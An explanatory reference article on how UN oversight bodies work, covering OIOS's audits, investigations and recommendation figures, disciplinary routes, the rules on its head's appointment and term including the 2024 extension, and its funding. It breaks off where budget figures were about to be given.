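# Internal oversight offices and external auditors of international organizations

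## What are oversight offices and external auditors, and why do international organizations need them?

International organizations are bodies that states set up together, usually by treaty, for work such as feeding refugees, setting health standards or inspecting nuclear plants. The United Nations is the best known. The UN system also includes funds and programmes such as UNICEF and specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization, each with its own budget, staff and head.

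Internal oversight offices and external auditors check how international organizations use their money and authority. An internal oversight office is a unit inside the organization that audits, investigates and evaluates it. An external auditor comes from outside, usually from a country's national audit office, and examines the organization's accounts and management on behalf of its member states. Companies and ministries have similar arrangements, but they also face scrutiny from courts, parliaments and reporters. International organizations mostly lack these outside checks, so they rely much more on their own auditors and investigators.

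### Why the usual checks are missing

A supplier cheated by a government ministry can usually sue it, and a prosecutor with a warrant can seize its files, but neither is normally possible with the UN. The *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of the UN* (1946) makes the organization, its property and its assets immune from every form of legal process unless the UN has expressly waived that immunity in a particular case. Specialized agencies have the same protection under a separate convention, which appears in UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series*. The underlying principle is usually called functional immunity, meaning that organizations and their officials are beyond the reach of domestic courts as long as they are performing their functions (Bradlow 2017). The rationale is that a host government could otherwise use its judges and police to influence an organization.

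A recent case shows how far this immunity extends. Roughly 100 Israeli plaintiffs, including survivors of the attack of 7 October 2023, sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in New York. They alleged that it had let Hamas divert its funds. The US Justice Department argued that the agency had to answer in American courts. The judge nevertheless dismissed the suit in 2025, ruling that UNRWA is part of the UN and therefore immune, according to TRT World's *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UNRWA of funding Hamas*. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs appealed, according to HonestReporting's *Infiltrated by Terrorists*, an early 2026 advocacy piece hostile to the agency.

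Immunity has gaps. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that organizations protected only by a US statute have the same immunity as foreign governments, which includes an exception for commercial activity. Some lower courts in the Netherlands have put a claimant's right to a hearing ahead of immunity when the claimant had nowhere else to bring the claim. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, adopted draft guidelines on disputes involving international organizations on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). The guidelines are a first-reading text and are not binding.

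Immunity mainly removes a deterrent. Rios and Flaherty argue in a law journal that managers who face neither criminal sanctions nor substantial damages lack the normal incentive to run their organizations lawfully. Flaherty writes as a practitioner and a critic of how these organizations treat their staff, and the argument leaves out managers' other motives, such as reputation and the next budget. But it does explain why an outsider with a grievance can rarely force an organization to disclose the facts.

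Parliaments and the press cannot easily scrutinize international organizations. A national parliament can summon its own ministers but cannot compel the head of a UN agency to appear. Freedom-of-information laws bind governments, not international organizations, and the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives inviolable. Many organizations publish a great deal, but under policies they write themselves. Lozinskiy (2023), in *Review of accountability frameworks in the United Nations system organizations*, found that even the documents setting out who answers to whom had in most cases been issued by the chief official only as internal papers for staff.

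The member states, the countries that belong to the organization and pay for it, act through a governing body, which is an assembly or board of their representatives. The governing body holds the executive head to account. The executive head is the organization's chief official, called the Secretary-General at the UN and a director-general or executive director elsewhere. Staff answer to the executive head. Most of the older frameworks that Lozinskiy reviewed describe this chain and little more, and none made clear who was accountable to whom and why.

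The chain is long, and the people at the top are busy. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Reference Risk Management, Oversight & Accountability Model for the UN System* (2014), which rests on interviews with nine agencies, found that boards typically have 30 to 36 members. Above an agency's board there may also be the Economic and Social Council, the General Assembly and the Assembly's budget committees. Each member state bears only a share of any loss, so none has much reason to spend its diplomats' time looking for losses. All nine agencies said their governing bodies were sufficiently engaged, but they were judging their own supervisors. Board members in New York or Geneva cannot see for themselves what happened to a grain shipment, so they need someone to go and check.

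### Four kinds of oversight work

Oversight staff do four different jobs, and offices differ in how many of them they take on.

- **Audit** tests whether rules and controls work. An auditor pulls fifty fuel purchases from a field office's books and checks whether each had the required competing bids.
- **Investigation** establishes whether a particular person broke the rules. A losing bidder writes that a purchasing officer asked for a bribe, and an investigator interviews the officer and reads the emails.
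- **Inspection** is a short, targeted look at one unit or one problem. An inspector spends a week at a regional office after complaints that posts stay empty and reports arrive late.
- **Evaluation** asks whether the work did any good. An evaluator compares school attendance in districts with and without a meals programme.

A programme can pass its audit and still achieve nothing, or meet its goals while someone in its accounts department steals from it. Auditors work from samples, while investigators need evidence against an individual that is strong enough for a disciplinary case.

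Investigators also need an agreed definition of fraud, which the UN system lacked until March 2017. The definition its organizations then adopted, set out in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Risk Management, Oversight and Accountability*, covers knowingly misrepresenting or concealing a fact to gain an undue benefit, avoid an obligation, or make someone else act to their own detriment. "Presumptive fraud" covers allegations that warrant an investigation and would, if substantiated, establish a fraud that cost the organization resources. Without common definitions, two agencies' fraud figures could differ because they had counted different things.

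Under the 2014 model, audit and investigation must be independent, as must evaluation in agencies that run programmes. At least two of the nine agencies had no evaluation function. Ethics offices, which advise staff on matters such as conflicts of interest, were separate from the other functions in all nine agencies.

### Who examines whom in the UN system

Four sorts of body share this work. The table gives the usual pattern, from which individual agencies depart in detail.

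| Body | Whom or what it examines | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight office (at the UN, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, or OIOS) | The organization's own departments, field offices and staff | The executive head, and usually the governing body as well |
| External auditor (for the UN and its funds and programmes, the Board of Auditors) | The organization's accounts and management | The governing body |
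| Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) | Organizations across the UN system, often several at once | The governing bodies and executive heads of those organizations |
| Audit committee | Internal and external audit, financial statements, risk management | The governing body and the executive head, as an adviser |

OIOS dates from 1994 and does all four kinds of work. The General Assembly set up the Board of Auditors in 1946. Its three members are the heads of national audit offices, known as supreme audit institutions. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the Board as completely independent and solely responsible for the conduct of its audits. Specialized agencies appoint their own external auditors.

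The JIU, a small group of inspectors that began work in the 1960s, compares practice across organizations. In its annual report, it calls itself the only external oversight mechanism that covers the whole system (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). Its inspectors can recommend changes but cannot order them. Audit committees are small panels of outside experts, mostly with backgrounds in finance and oversight. All nine agencies in the 2014 exercise had one, and each committee sent its board an annual report.

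The division is less clear in practice, and at least two of the nine agencies complained that internal and external auditors overlapped. The Joint Inspection Unit's *Sixty Years of Independent Oversight* describes a 2026 panel with senior people from OIOS, the Board of Auditors and the JIU, who acknowledged "oversight fatigue" among organizations that deal with auditors, evaluators, investigators and donors' reviewers at the same time. The panelists recommended coordination and more reliance on one another's work. That saves effort, but it also makes it easier for an error in the first review to pass into the second.

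### The three lines model

UN organizations describe their arrangements using the "three lines" model, which comes from the private sector. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors first suggested it in 2011, and UN organizations endorsed it as their common reference in 2014.

Suppose a country office buys medicines. The manager who places the order, checks the delivery and signs the invoice is the first line, because the people who do the work are responsible for its risks. Risk, budget and compliance staff are the second line. They set spending limits, watch for odd patterns and ask questions. Internal oversight is the third line. Its auditors take no part in the purchase and later check whether the manager and the compliance staff did their jobs.

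External audit lies outside the model because all three lines consist of the organization's own staff, who work under its executive head. An external auditor has a mandate from the governing body and can return to a national audit office. That distance has a drawback. Outside bodies can act as additional lines of defence but generally gather less extensive information about risk than the three internal lines do, according to a 2013 paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The UN's 2014 diagram is inconsistent, showing external audit as a separate column at the edge but also listing external auditors under the third line. Audit committees also fall outside the formal model, according to the Joint Inspection Unit's *Independent Oversight Mechanisms in the United Nations System* (2026).

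A bigger limitation of the model is that it is poorly suited to dealing with misuse of power at the top. Senior management sits above the lines, next to the governing body, as one of the two parties that the lines serve, and it is also responsible for making the lines work together. The model therefore suits the case of a crooked executive head much less well than that of a crooked purchasing officer, since the third line has to report on one of its own clients. The IIA reissued the model on 8 July 2026, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* page describes the new version as aimed primarily at the board, which is a shift in the right direction. The Joint Inspection Unit's programme of work for 2026 includes a review of how well UN organizations have applied the 2014 version.

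### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an institution, with standing power to audit and investigate it and to report to an authority above the institution's head. The best-known examples are in the US federal government, where a 1978 law placed inspectors general in major departments and required them to report to Congress as well as to the department's head.

Inspectors general and internal auditors both work inside the institution and examine the same accounts. The IIA defines an internal auditor's purpose as giving assurance and advice that help the organization improve its operations and manage risk. Internal auditors typically report to management and the board on whether a control works. An inspector general can also open a case against a named person, however senior, and report to an authority above the head of the institution, who cannot lawfully prevent it. An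 office's title is not a reliable guide to its role. An "inspector general" whose reports go no further than the executive head is an internal auditor with investigators, while an internal oversight office comes close to being an inspector general if its right to report to the governing body is protected.

### Why independence is the central question, and what it costs

Oversight offices need to be able to report to the governing body and open cases freely because the person under examination often has power over the examiner's job. An executive head may be able to avoid scrutiny by appointing a cautious oversight director, leaving investigator posts vacant, or asking for a report to be delayed until after the board meets. Even without a threat, staff who expect their contracts to depend on the head's goodwill may choose less sensitive subjects.

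The 2026 panel divided independence into four parts, which roughly match these pressures. Structural independence concerns reporting lines and governance. Operational independence means being free to choose and carry out reviews without interference. Financial independence means adequate and predictable money. Professional independence, meaning objectivity and adherence to standards, depends more on the individual. An office can have one kind and lack another. For example, a director who is protected from dismissal but has money for only two investigators can't do much oversight. At least two of the nine agencies in the 2014 exercise outsourced parts of their ethics, audit or investigation work because they could not afford to do it all themselves.

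Most practitioners don't think oversight staff should be as separate as possible from the rest of the organization. IIA-Australia's *Connecting the dots* (2026) reports a warning from leaders of the profession that too much stress on independence has sometimes led audit teams to isolate themselves. Managers who see an auditor as a hostile stranger hand over only the documents requested. Much of what matters in an organization is never written down, and staff share it with people they know and trust. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no risk to internal audit's independence in sharing responsibilities with risk and compliance staff. That figure deserves some caution, since the respondents were judging arrangements in their own line of work. It also concerns cooperation with colleagues, so it is little evidence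 about pressure from a chief executive.

Complete independence would also leave nobody to oversee the oversight office. Its investigators can read staff correspondence and end careers, and the immunity that protects the organization from national courts also covers their mistakes. Like any other unit, the office can waste money, delay a complaint or pursue a grudge. Audit committees, external auditors and outside quality reviews provide some control. According to the UN Chief Executives Board, agencies have submitted their oversight functions to "independent quality assurance or self-assessments", but self-assessment is a weak check on an office that wants to hide problems. Audit committees are better placed because their members belong to neither management nor the board, but they can only advise. If a governing body wants more than advice, it has to use its own authority over the oversight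 office, and some of its member states may have their own reasons to want a particular inquiry to go slowly.

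## How does the UN's internal oversight office work?

The General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) on 29 July 1994, in resolution 48/218 B. Member states had complained for years about waste and loose controls in the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. The United States, which paid the largest share of the budget, wanted the UN to have an inspector general on the American model. A US law passed that April held back part of the country's dues until the UN had one.

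The Assembly settled on a weaker arrangement. According to OIOS's *Who we are*, the resolution made the office "operationally independent under the authority of the Secretary-General" and gave it the task of helping the Secretary-General carry out internal oversight. OIOS therefore sits under the executive head whose managers it audits, but it also reports to the Assembly.

The office can open any audit, inspection or investigation it considers necessary, without waiting for a request. Its staff have unrestricted access to UN personnel and documents, and its head, an Under-Secretary-General, can submit reports directly to the General Assembly, according to OIOS's *How we work*. However, OIOS cannot order a manager to change a procedure, make anyone repay money, or dismiss staff.

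The mandate of the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) covers everything under the Secretary-General's authority. That includes the main offices in New York, Geneva, Nairobi and Vienna, five regional commissions, peacekeeping and political missions, and some bodies with their own administrations, such as the refugee agency UNHCR. Specialized agencies have their own oversight offices, but some of them use OIOS's investigators. In the year to June 2025, for example, OIOS completed ten investigations for the International Civil Aviation Organization.

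### Three divisions

The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has an Internal Audit Division, an Inspection and Evaluation Division and an Investigations Division. It publishes two yearly reports on their work. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025 and excludes peace operations (peacekeeping and political missions). *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) covers calendar year 2025.

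| Division | Reports outside peace operations, July 2024–June 2025 | Recommendations in those reports | Reports on peace operations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Audit | 62 | 359 | 56 |
| Inspection and Evaluation | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Investigations | 235 | 203 | 421 |
| Total | 305 | 576 | 487 |

The number of reports is a poor guide to how the office's work is divided. An investigation report usually concerns one person or incident, while an audit may cover a whole country operation, which is why 62 audits produced more recommendations than 235 investigations.

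The Inspection and Evaluation Division is by far the smallest division in OIOS. It aims to examine every UN programme once every eight years, but OIOS acknowledged in 2025 that a shortage of resources had lengthened that cycle. Evaluators were also doing more of their work remotely, which makes it harder to hear from the people a programme is supposed to help.

### How an audit runs

Each September the Internal Audit Division starts a risk assessment for the following year. Auditors go back over earlier findings, talk to managers and consult other oversight bodies. They then build a work plan meant to cover every critical or high risk within three years and every medium risk within five. They review the plan at least quarterly, so an audit of a new risk can replace a less urgent one. This description comes from *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026) by the Independent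 Audit Advisory Committee, which reviews the office's plans and budget for the Assembly.

The division has fallen behind its targets. It planned 41 reports for 2024 and issued 37, nine of them late. OIOS expects to produce 41 peacekeeping audits in 2026–27, compared with 48 if the division were fully staffed. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee doubts that the division is still meeting its three-year and five-year targets.

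The Committee also had reservations about OIOS's decision to steer its audits away from units affected by UN80 until 2027. UN80 is the Secretary-General's cost-cutting reform, which is merging and restructuring parts of the Secretariat, and OIOS wanted the affected units to be able to concentrate on the changes. The Committee warned that new risks may appear in those units during the transition. OIOS has a reasonable case, since auditing controls that are about to disappear is of little use. But a unit in the middle of a merger has new approvers and departing staff, and OIOS will not be looking at it closely during that time.

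An audit finished in June 2025 examined payments to help UN staff in Ethiopia secure their homes. The auditors found that three offices had not followed the guidelines properly and had overpaid staff by an estimated $702,000 in total, nearly $630,000 of it at the UN's Economic Commission for Africa. They made eight recommendations.

OIOS marks each recommendation as "critical" or "important". Managers must act on critical recommendations at once, because inaction could do grave damage, and on important ones in good time. Critical recommendations are rare. In the year to June 2025, OIOS issued seven among the 1,314 recommendations it made across all its work, including peace operations. All seven went to UNHCR, and five concerned its operations and partners in Ethiopia. In OIOS's public list, the ten audits numbered 2026/023 to 2026/032 have 47 important recommendations and no critical ones.

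Managers can reject a recommendation but almost never do. Outside peace operations, they accepted 573 of 576. One of the three refusals came from UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for cities. Auditors had found that some of its partner organizations split contracts to get around procurement procedures and charged projects for unrelated expenses. They recommended that UN-Habitat ensure that all project spending was properly documented and that partners followed procurement policy. UN-Habitat declined, saying it lacked the resources.

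A 99.5% acceptance rate could mean that the advice is sound, or that auditors have learned what managers will accept. The figure fits both.

OIOS publishes an audit report 30 days after issuing it, and it follows up every quarter on what managers have done. Its website gives an implementation rate for each published audit.

### What the recommendation figures show

Across all its work, OIOS had 1,209 open recommendations on 1 July 2024. Over the following year it issued 1,314 more and closed 1,523, which left 1,000 open. It listed 168 of the closed recommendations as not implemented. Managers had therefore implemented, at least to OIOS's satisfaction, about 89% of the recommendations closed that year and about 54% of all those open at any point in the year. The 54% figure slightly understates their performance, because about half of the 1,000 still open were not yet due.

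Of the 168 recommendations closed without implementation, OIOS judged 74 too difficult to implement or no longer actionable. For 27, managers had taken substantial action but less than the auditors asked for, and later audits had superseded another 26. The number of very old open recommendations also fell that year. In June 2024 Secretariat entities had 107 open recommendations issued in 2020 or earlier, and a year later they had 41 issued in 2021 or earlier. OIOS closed 131 recommendations of that age without implementation during the year, so part of the fall came from giving up on them.

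The worst backlog is in information technology. A follow-up review in December 2024 found that more than 70 audit recommendations on how the Secretariat governs its computer systems had been pending for a long time. It called for more attention from senior leaders.

OIOS estimated that its audit recommendations for the year were worth $4.2 million, all of it overpayments that the UN might recover. UN bodies recovered $125,925 in the same period, or about 3% of that amount. Half of the estimate came from UNHCR's overpayments to partner organizations, mostly in Egypt. A third came from peacekeeping and political missions that had overpaid their own staff, although the report otherwise excludes those missions.

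The United Nations' *Internal oversight* lists the office's approved funding for 2025 as $72.8 million, and OIOS recovers far less than that. The office was never meant to pay for itself. It counts only sums that it can calculate accurately, and gives no dollar value to fraud that stronger controls prevented.

None of these figures measures whether the UN runs better as a result. An auditor can close a recommendation because a manager has written the requested procedure, even if staff carry on as before. Also, nearly half of the year's recommendations came from investigations, and those mostly concern what to do about one person.

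The best evidence of OIOS's effects comes from its triennial reviews, in which evaluators return to a programme three years after they examined it. A 2025 review of the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean found that the commission had carried out all three earlier recommendations and that more Caribbean countries were taking part in its events. The rise in participation is more informative than a closure rate, though it might have happened anyway. OIOS has skipped some of these reviews because of the UN's cash shortage.

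### From complaint to investigation

Staff, contractors and members of the public can report suspected misconduct to OIOS. Intake staff then decide what should happen to each report.

| | Outside peace operations, July 2024–June 2025 | Peace operations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of misconduct received | 1,036 | 846 |
| Assigned for investigation | 241 (23%) | 316 (37%) |
| Referred or redirected elsewhere | 508 (49%) | 292 (35%) |
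| Filed for information | 250 (24%) | 198 (23%) |
| Still under review | 37 (4%) | 40 (5%) |

Fewer than a quarter of the reports from outside peace operations led to an OIOS investigation. The largest group went to other parts of the Secretariat or to organizations outside it. Some of those complaints belonged elsewhere. Others, such as many harassment complaints, can go to a fact-finding panel, which managers set up from a roster of staff with some OIOS training. Referring complaints keeps OIOS's investigators free for more serious cases, but it can also return a complaint to the department the complainant was trying to bypass.

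Trust is already low in some parts of the UN. In a 2021 staff survey at the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, only 13% of respondents believed the department dealt with unethical behaviour.

In the cases they keep, investigators collect documents, interview witnesses and sometimes use forensic tests. One staff member claimed a rent subsidy using a draft lease, and investigators found that the signed version had a lower rent. The UN deducted the $7,128 overpayment from the person's pay. In two other cases, DNA analysis confirmed that the accused peacekeepers had fathered the children of local women. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, OIOS completed 57 investigations, one for each staff member implicated, into 1,413 irregular medical insurance claims. Another 49 investigations were still under way. OIOS also established that three medical providers had colluded with staff to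 fabricate claims.

The Congo cases help explain why the number of investigations can jump from year to year, since a single scheme can produce dozens of files once someone finds it.

Investigations took an average of 11.4 months in the year to June 2025, almost four months less than a year earlier. By 2026 the Independent Audit Advisory Committee reported an average of 10.6 months. The backlog still grew because complaints rose faster than investigators could close cases. OIOS received 1,765 cases in 2023, 1,848 in 2024 and a record 2,051 in 2025. Nobody has established the cause of the increase, which could be more misconduct or more willingness to report it, and the Committee has repeatedly asked for an analysis.

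People who report misconduct or give evidence can ask the UN's Ethics Office for protection against retaliation, and the Ethics Office refers some of these requests to OIOS for investigation. In the year to June 2025, OIOS received ten such referrals from outside peace operations and completed two investigations, one of which led to a recommendation. It received no new referrals from peace operations in 2025. Those missions produced 846 reports of misconduct that year, so it seems unlikely that nobody there faced retaliation.

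Some cases end without findings against anyone. Of the 235 investigation outputs outside peace operations, 150 were full investigation reports and 65 were notices that closed a case. The other 20 were advisories, which warn managers about a weakness that investigators noticed during an investigation, such as poor supervision of official cars.

### Who decides on discipline

OIOS's role largely ends when it hands over its findings. Cases against staff go to the Office of Human Resources. The Office of Legal Affairs receives cases that the UN may refer to national authorities, and the Department of Operational Support considers sanctions against suppliers. Findings about soldiers and police officers go to their country's diplomatic mission, because their own governments punish them.

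Under the Secretariat's 2017 instruction on disciplinary matters, human resources officials decide whether the evidence supports formal allegations. If they think it does, they send the allegations to the staff member, who can reply. The Under-Secretary-General for management then decides, on the Secretary-General's behalf, on a penalty ranging from a written censure to dismissal. Management needs clear and convincing evidence to end someone's employment, but a lighter penalty requires only that the misconduct more likely happened than not.

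Keeping investigators out of the verdict makes sense, because people who have spent a year building a case are badly placed to judge it. But this leaves managers to decide what happens to the findings of the office that oversees management. They can conclude that the evidence is insufficient or choose a mild penalty. OIOS publishes its audits but not its investigation reports, so outsiders cannot easily compare the findings with the outcomes.

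The General Assembly gets a partial view from the Secretary-General's yearly report on disciplinary measures, which the UN issues with a compendium of cases since July 2009.

Staff can also leave before the process ends, and management cannot then dismiss them. One staff member resigned while OIOS was still investigating them for outside business activities and false claims for home leave. The UN recovered $31,019 from the person's final pay.

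### Appeals to the UN tribunals

Because the UN has legal immunity, its staff take employment disputes to its own tribunals. A staff member who receives a disciplinary penalty can challenge it before the UN Dispute Tribunal, whose professional judges sit in New York, Geneva and Nairobi. The judges ask whether management has established the facts, whether those facts amount to misconduct, whether the penalty is proportionate and whether the process was fair. They can cancel the decision or order compensation. Either side can then appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal.

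The UN Dispute Tribunal and Appeals Tribunal review decisions by the Secretary-General's administration, and a report by the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) is not such a decision. In *Koda v. Secretary-General* (2011), the Appeals Tribunal reasoned that the Secretary-General has no power to interfere with the contents of an individual OIOS report, and that the Dispute Tribunal, which can review only the Secretary-General's decisions, has no such power either. But if management relies on a report to punish someone, the judges can examine it, and a badly flawed report can lead them to overturn the penalty.

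OIOS's independence from the Secretary-General limits the judges' power to review its work. A staff member whom OIOS has criticized but management has not punished therefore has little to appeal against, and the same is largely true of a complainant whose report OIOS has closed without further action.

### Who checks the quality of OIOS's work

OIOS has commissioned an outside quality assessment of each of its three functions to check the work against its mandate, UN rules and professional standards. The assessors made 22 recommendations on investigations, nine on internal audit, and seven on inspection and evaluation. OIOS reported in August 2025 that it had completed 23 of the 38. Six of the nine on internal audit were still open a year after OIOS first reported them.

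The assessors recommended that OIOS strengthen and better document its evaluation methods, do more to evaluate outcomes, and align its planning more closely with the Secretariat's needs. Closer alignment would make evaluations more useful to managers, but it could limit the office's freedom to pick awkward subjects.

Complaints about OIOS's own staff are awkward because its Investigations Division may handle them. The list of investigations for the year to June 2025 includes two such cases, and the division issued the reports on both. One, about suspected entitlement fraud, was closed. The other was about prohibited conduct, a category that covers harassment, discrimination and abuse of authority.

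Both yearly reports include a short section on impediments, where OIOS can tell the Assembly if anyone has obstructed its work. OIOS reported no inappropriate limits on the scope of its work in either one. In the 2025 report, it also described longer audit cycles, unfinished reviews and hiring restrictions that had left most of the investigations division's newly approved posts empty.

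## How much power does the head of an organization have over its oversight office?

In most UN organizations, the executive head chooses who runs the oversight office, decides whether that person's contract continues, and has a large say over the office's budget. Executive heads can therefore usually put pressure on the office without ordering it to drop a case. Each of these decisions is also a normal part of management and usually has an ordinary explanation, such as a shortage of funds, so outsiders, and sometimes the office's own staff, find it hard to tell deliberate pressure from routine administration.

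The fullest comparison across the UN system is *State of the Internal Audit Function in the United Nations System* (Sukayri and Terzi, 2016), a Joint Inspection Unit review of 22 internal audit services based on questionnaires, surveys and interviews. Some organizations may have changed their rules since then. The review is about audit, but much of it also applies to investigation, because 17 of the 22 services shared a head with their organization's investigators.

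The Institute of Internal Auditors wants an organization's board to approve the auditors' charter, plan and budget, and the appointment, removal and pay of their head. Sukayri and Terzi thought this impractical for UN governing bodies, which are political assemblies that meet only a few times a year. They asked only that the governing body approve the charter, question the head of oversight about the annual report, and give its views on that person's hiring and dismissal.

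At 13 of the 22 services, including those of the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Food Programme, the charter did not need the governing body's approval. A charter defines what auditors may examine and on whose authority, so an executive head who can amend it alone can weaken most of the other protections.

### Appointment

Nobody has to discuss why an executive head picked a cautious person to run the oversight office, and the appointee may be well qualified.

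OIOS is better protected from the head of its organization than most oversight offices are. The Secretary-General appoints its head after consulting member states, and the General Assembly must approve the choice. The candidate must be an expert in a field such as accounting, auditing, investigations or law. As a general rule, nobody may succeed a compatriot in a senior post, and no group of states may monopolize one. These conditions date from the 1994 resolution, and Secretary-General António Guterres repeated them in the United Nations' *Extension of the appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2024).

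In practice the Assembly considers a single nominee and may approve the appointment without a vote. In 2019 Guterres consulted the chairs of the UN's regional groups and then nominated Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Nominates Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services*. The Assembly approved the appointment without a vote on 17 October, as Trend's *UN General Assembly approves appointment of new head* (2019) reported. Ndiaye's term began eight days later. Member states could have refused, but that would have left OIOS without a head while the Secretary-General looked for someone else.

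Ndiaye had run OIOS's audit division and UNICEF's audit and investigations office before becoming a UNICEF deputy executive director in charge of management. Someone with that career knows where to look for problems, but has also spent years as a colleague of the managers under review. The appointment rule covers only nationality and expertise, so the Secretary-General decides how to weigh that knowledge against those ties.

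Elsewhere in the UN system, the executive head could usually appoint and dismiss the head of oversight. Sukayri and Terzi found that eight organizations consulted the governing body about the appointment and nine consulted the audit committee. Only a few, such as the World Food Programme and UNESCO, consulted both. Consultation makes it harder for the executive head to explain an odd choice, but the decision is still the executive head's. At some international bodies outside the UN system, such as the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, the board appoints an inspector general instead.

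### Length of term and removal

If an oversight head's contract comes up for renewal every year, the executive head will decide on it within months of any critical report. Both of them know this, which puts pressure on the oversight head even if neither mentions it. A long fixed term removes most of that pressure, and a ban on renewal removes the rest.

The head of OIOS serves a single five-year term. The Secretary-General can dismiss the head only for cause and only with the Assembly's approval. A Secretary-General who wanted to remove a troublesome head would therefore have to justify the dismissal to member states.

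In 2016 roughly half of the audit services had no limit on their head's term. Where limits existed, they usually allowed one or two terms. UNDP, the UN's development agency, and UNICEF both used a five-year term that could be renewed once. UNDP thought the executive head should decide on renewal after consulting the audit committee. Under this arrangement, the oversight head faces the most pressure late in the first term, when he or she knows the organization well.

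Sukayri and Terzi recommended a single term of five to seven years, with no later job in the same organization. UNICEF and the UN's population fund, UNFPA, objected that people on a single five-year term start looking for their next job halfway through. Other interviewees thought banning later employment would waste experienced staff. Shorter terms also require more money and time, especially in small offices that have no senior deputy to take over.

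UNICEF and UNFPA have a point, since many suitable jobs are in other UN organizations, and an oversight head who hopes for one may not want a reputation as a troublemaker. A bar on later jobs in the same organization does nothing about that, but it does stop the executive head under scrutiny from offering the next job, which is the more direct conflict of interest. Only about a third of the organizations had such a bar in 2016. The conditions Guterres listed from the 1994 resolution do not include one for OIOS.

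An executive head who wants to remove the head of oversight rarely needs to dismiss them. If the oversight head has no fixed term, the executive head can let the contract lapse or abolish the job by reorganizing the office. Sukayri and Terzi recommended that executive heads consult both the governing body and the audit committee before ending an oversight head's tenure. An executive head can avoid this consultation by letting the contract expire, unless the rules also cover renewals, as the inspectors wanted.

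### The 2024 extension

Ndiaye's term was due to end on 24 October 2024. On 5 August, Guterres asked the Assembly to make an exception to the 1994 resolution and extend the term by two years, to 24 October 2026.

According to the United Nations note, Guterres wanted Ndiaye to keep directing OIOS's response to outside quality assessments of its three functions, and to provide continuity while the office acted on a final review of the whole office. Ndiaye had commissioned the assessments to prepare for the Assembly's examination of OIOS's functions and reporting arrangements, which takes place every five years and was next due in the 2024–25 session. The final review would follow the assessments, and Guterres would then report to the Assembly. His report was originally due in late 2024, but a budget committee had recommended that the assessments take place one after another instead of at the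 same time, so the report was expected later in the session or in the second half of 2025.

Ndiaye stayed in office and was still listed as head in an organization chart that OIOS (2025) published on 28 February 2025, four months after her original term had ended. The UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025), adopted on 11 April as resolution 79/282, then reaffirmed the single five-year term, the rule that the Assembly had set aside. It asked the Secretary-General to ensure that "future appointments" fully complied with the 1994 resolution, so Ndiaye's extension remained in place.

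There were reasons to favor continuity. OIOS was still working through the assessors' recommendations in August 2025. The February 2025 chart also lists no name for the post of Assistant Secretary-General, the second most senior in OIOS, so a new head might have arrived without an experienced deputy.

The case for a two-year exception is weaker. The UN had known the end date since 2019, and in its 2020–21 session the Assembly had endorsed the recommendation to stagger the assessments. That left more than three years to plan for a handover. A new head could also have carried out the recommendations, and might have been less attached to the practices the assessors had criticized.

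The review that justified the extension did not go as planned either, because the Assembly ended it before the final assessment was finished. The Assembly closed the five-year examination in April 2025 with a resolution of two operative paragraphs and scheduled the next one for its 84th session, which opens in 2029. In August 2025, OIOS still expected the final assessment, which covers its overall governance and reporting, to finish in 2026.

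The extension also created an incentive that the single term was meant to prevent. A single term works because the Secretary-General has nothing to offer the head of OIOS. In 2024 the Secretary-General was asking member states to give the incumbent two more years of senior employment while OIOS was auditing the Secretary-General's departments. No public evidence suggests that Ndiaye softened any report, but this would be hard to detect because a softened audit looks much like one that found little. Later heads of OIOS will also know that an exception is possible. Resolution 79/282 makes another exception more embarrassing, but the Assembly overrode the same rule in 2024 and could do so again.

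The extension also moved the next appointment to the end of Guterres's time in office, which finishes on 31 December 2026. If Ndiaye had left on time, the next head of OIOS would have served until late 2029, including almost three years under a Secretary-General who had not chosen them. Now either Guterres will fill the post in his last months in office, or the next Secretary-General will choose the person who oversees the Secretariat throughout that Secretary-General's first five-year term.

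The UN set a deadline of 28 July 2026 for applications, according to *OIOS*, a copy of the vacancy notice from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. It had not publicly announced a successor by early December, and it is unclear who has led the office since 24 October. Guterres had asked for the extension partly to avoid a break in leadership.

### Budget

An executive head can weaken an oversight office by holding its budget steady while complaints rise, and can defend the decision by pointing out that every other department is also short of money.

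Across the organizations that Sukayri and Terzi reviewed, internal audit took 0.25% of total spending on average. Fewer than half of the executive heads thought their audit services had enough money and staff, although they approved those budgets themselves. When money is short, auditors choose subjects based more on what they can afford to examine and less on the risk assessment. UNDP, UNESCO and some others paid for internal audit partly with extrabudgetary funding, which comes from outside the regular budget and can rise and fall with donors' projects.

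OIOS used to have a more serious version of this problem. In *Funding Arrangements Impede Independence of Internal Auditors* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OIOS depended on money from the funds, programmes and other bodies that it audited. Their managers could refuse permission for a piece of work or decline to pay for it, and OIOS had failed to examine some high-risk areas in time. The best-known example is the Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq. In 2011 the GAO found progress on independence and staffing, but continuing problems with funding and long-standing vacancies.

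Today about four-fifths of OIOS's funding comes from assessed contributions, the dues that member states must pay. The Secretariat's budget staff send OIOS's proposed budget to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee. The figures below come from the committee's reports on the United Nations budgets for 2025 and 2026.

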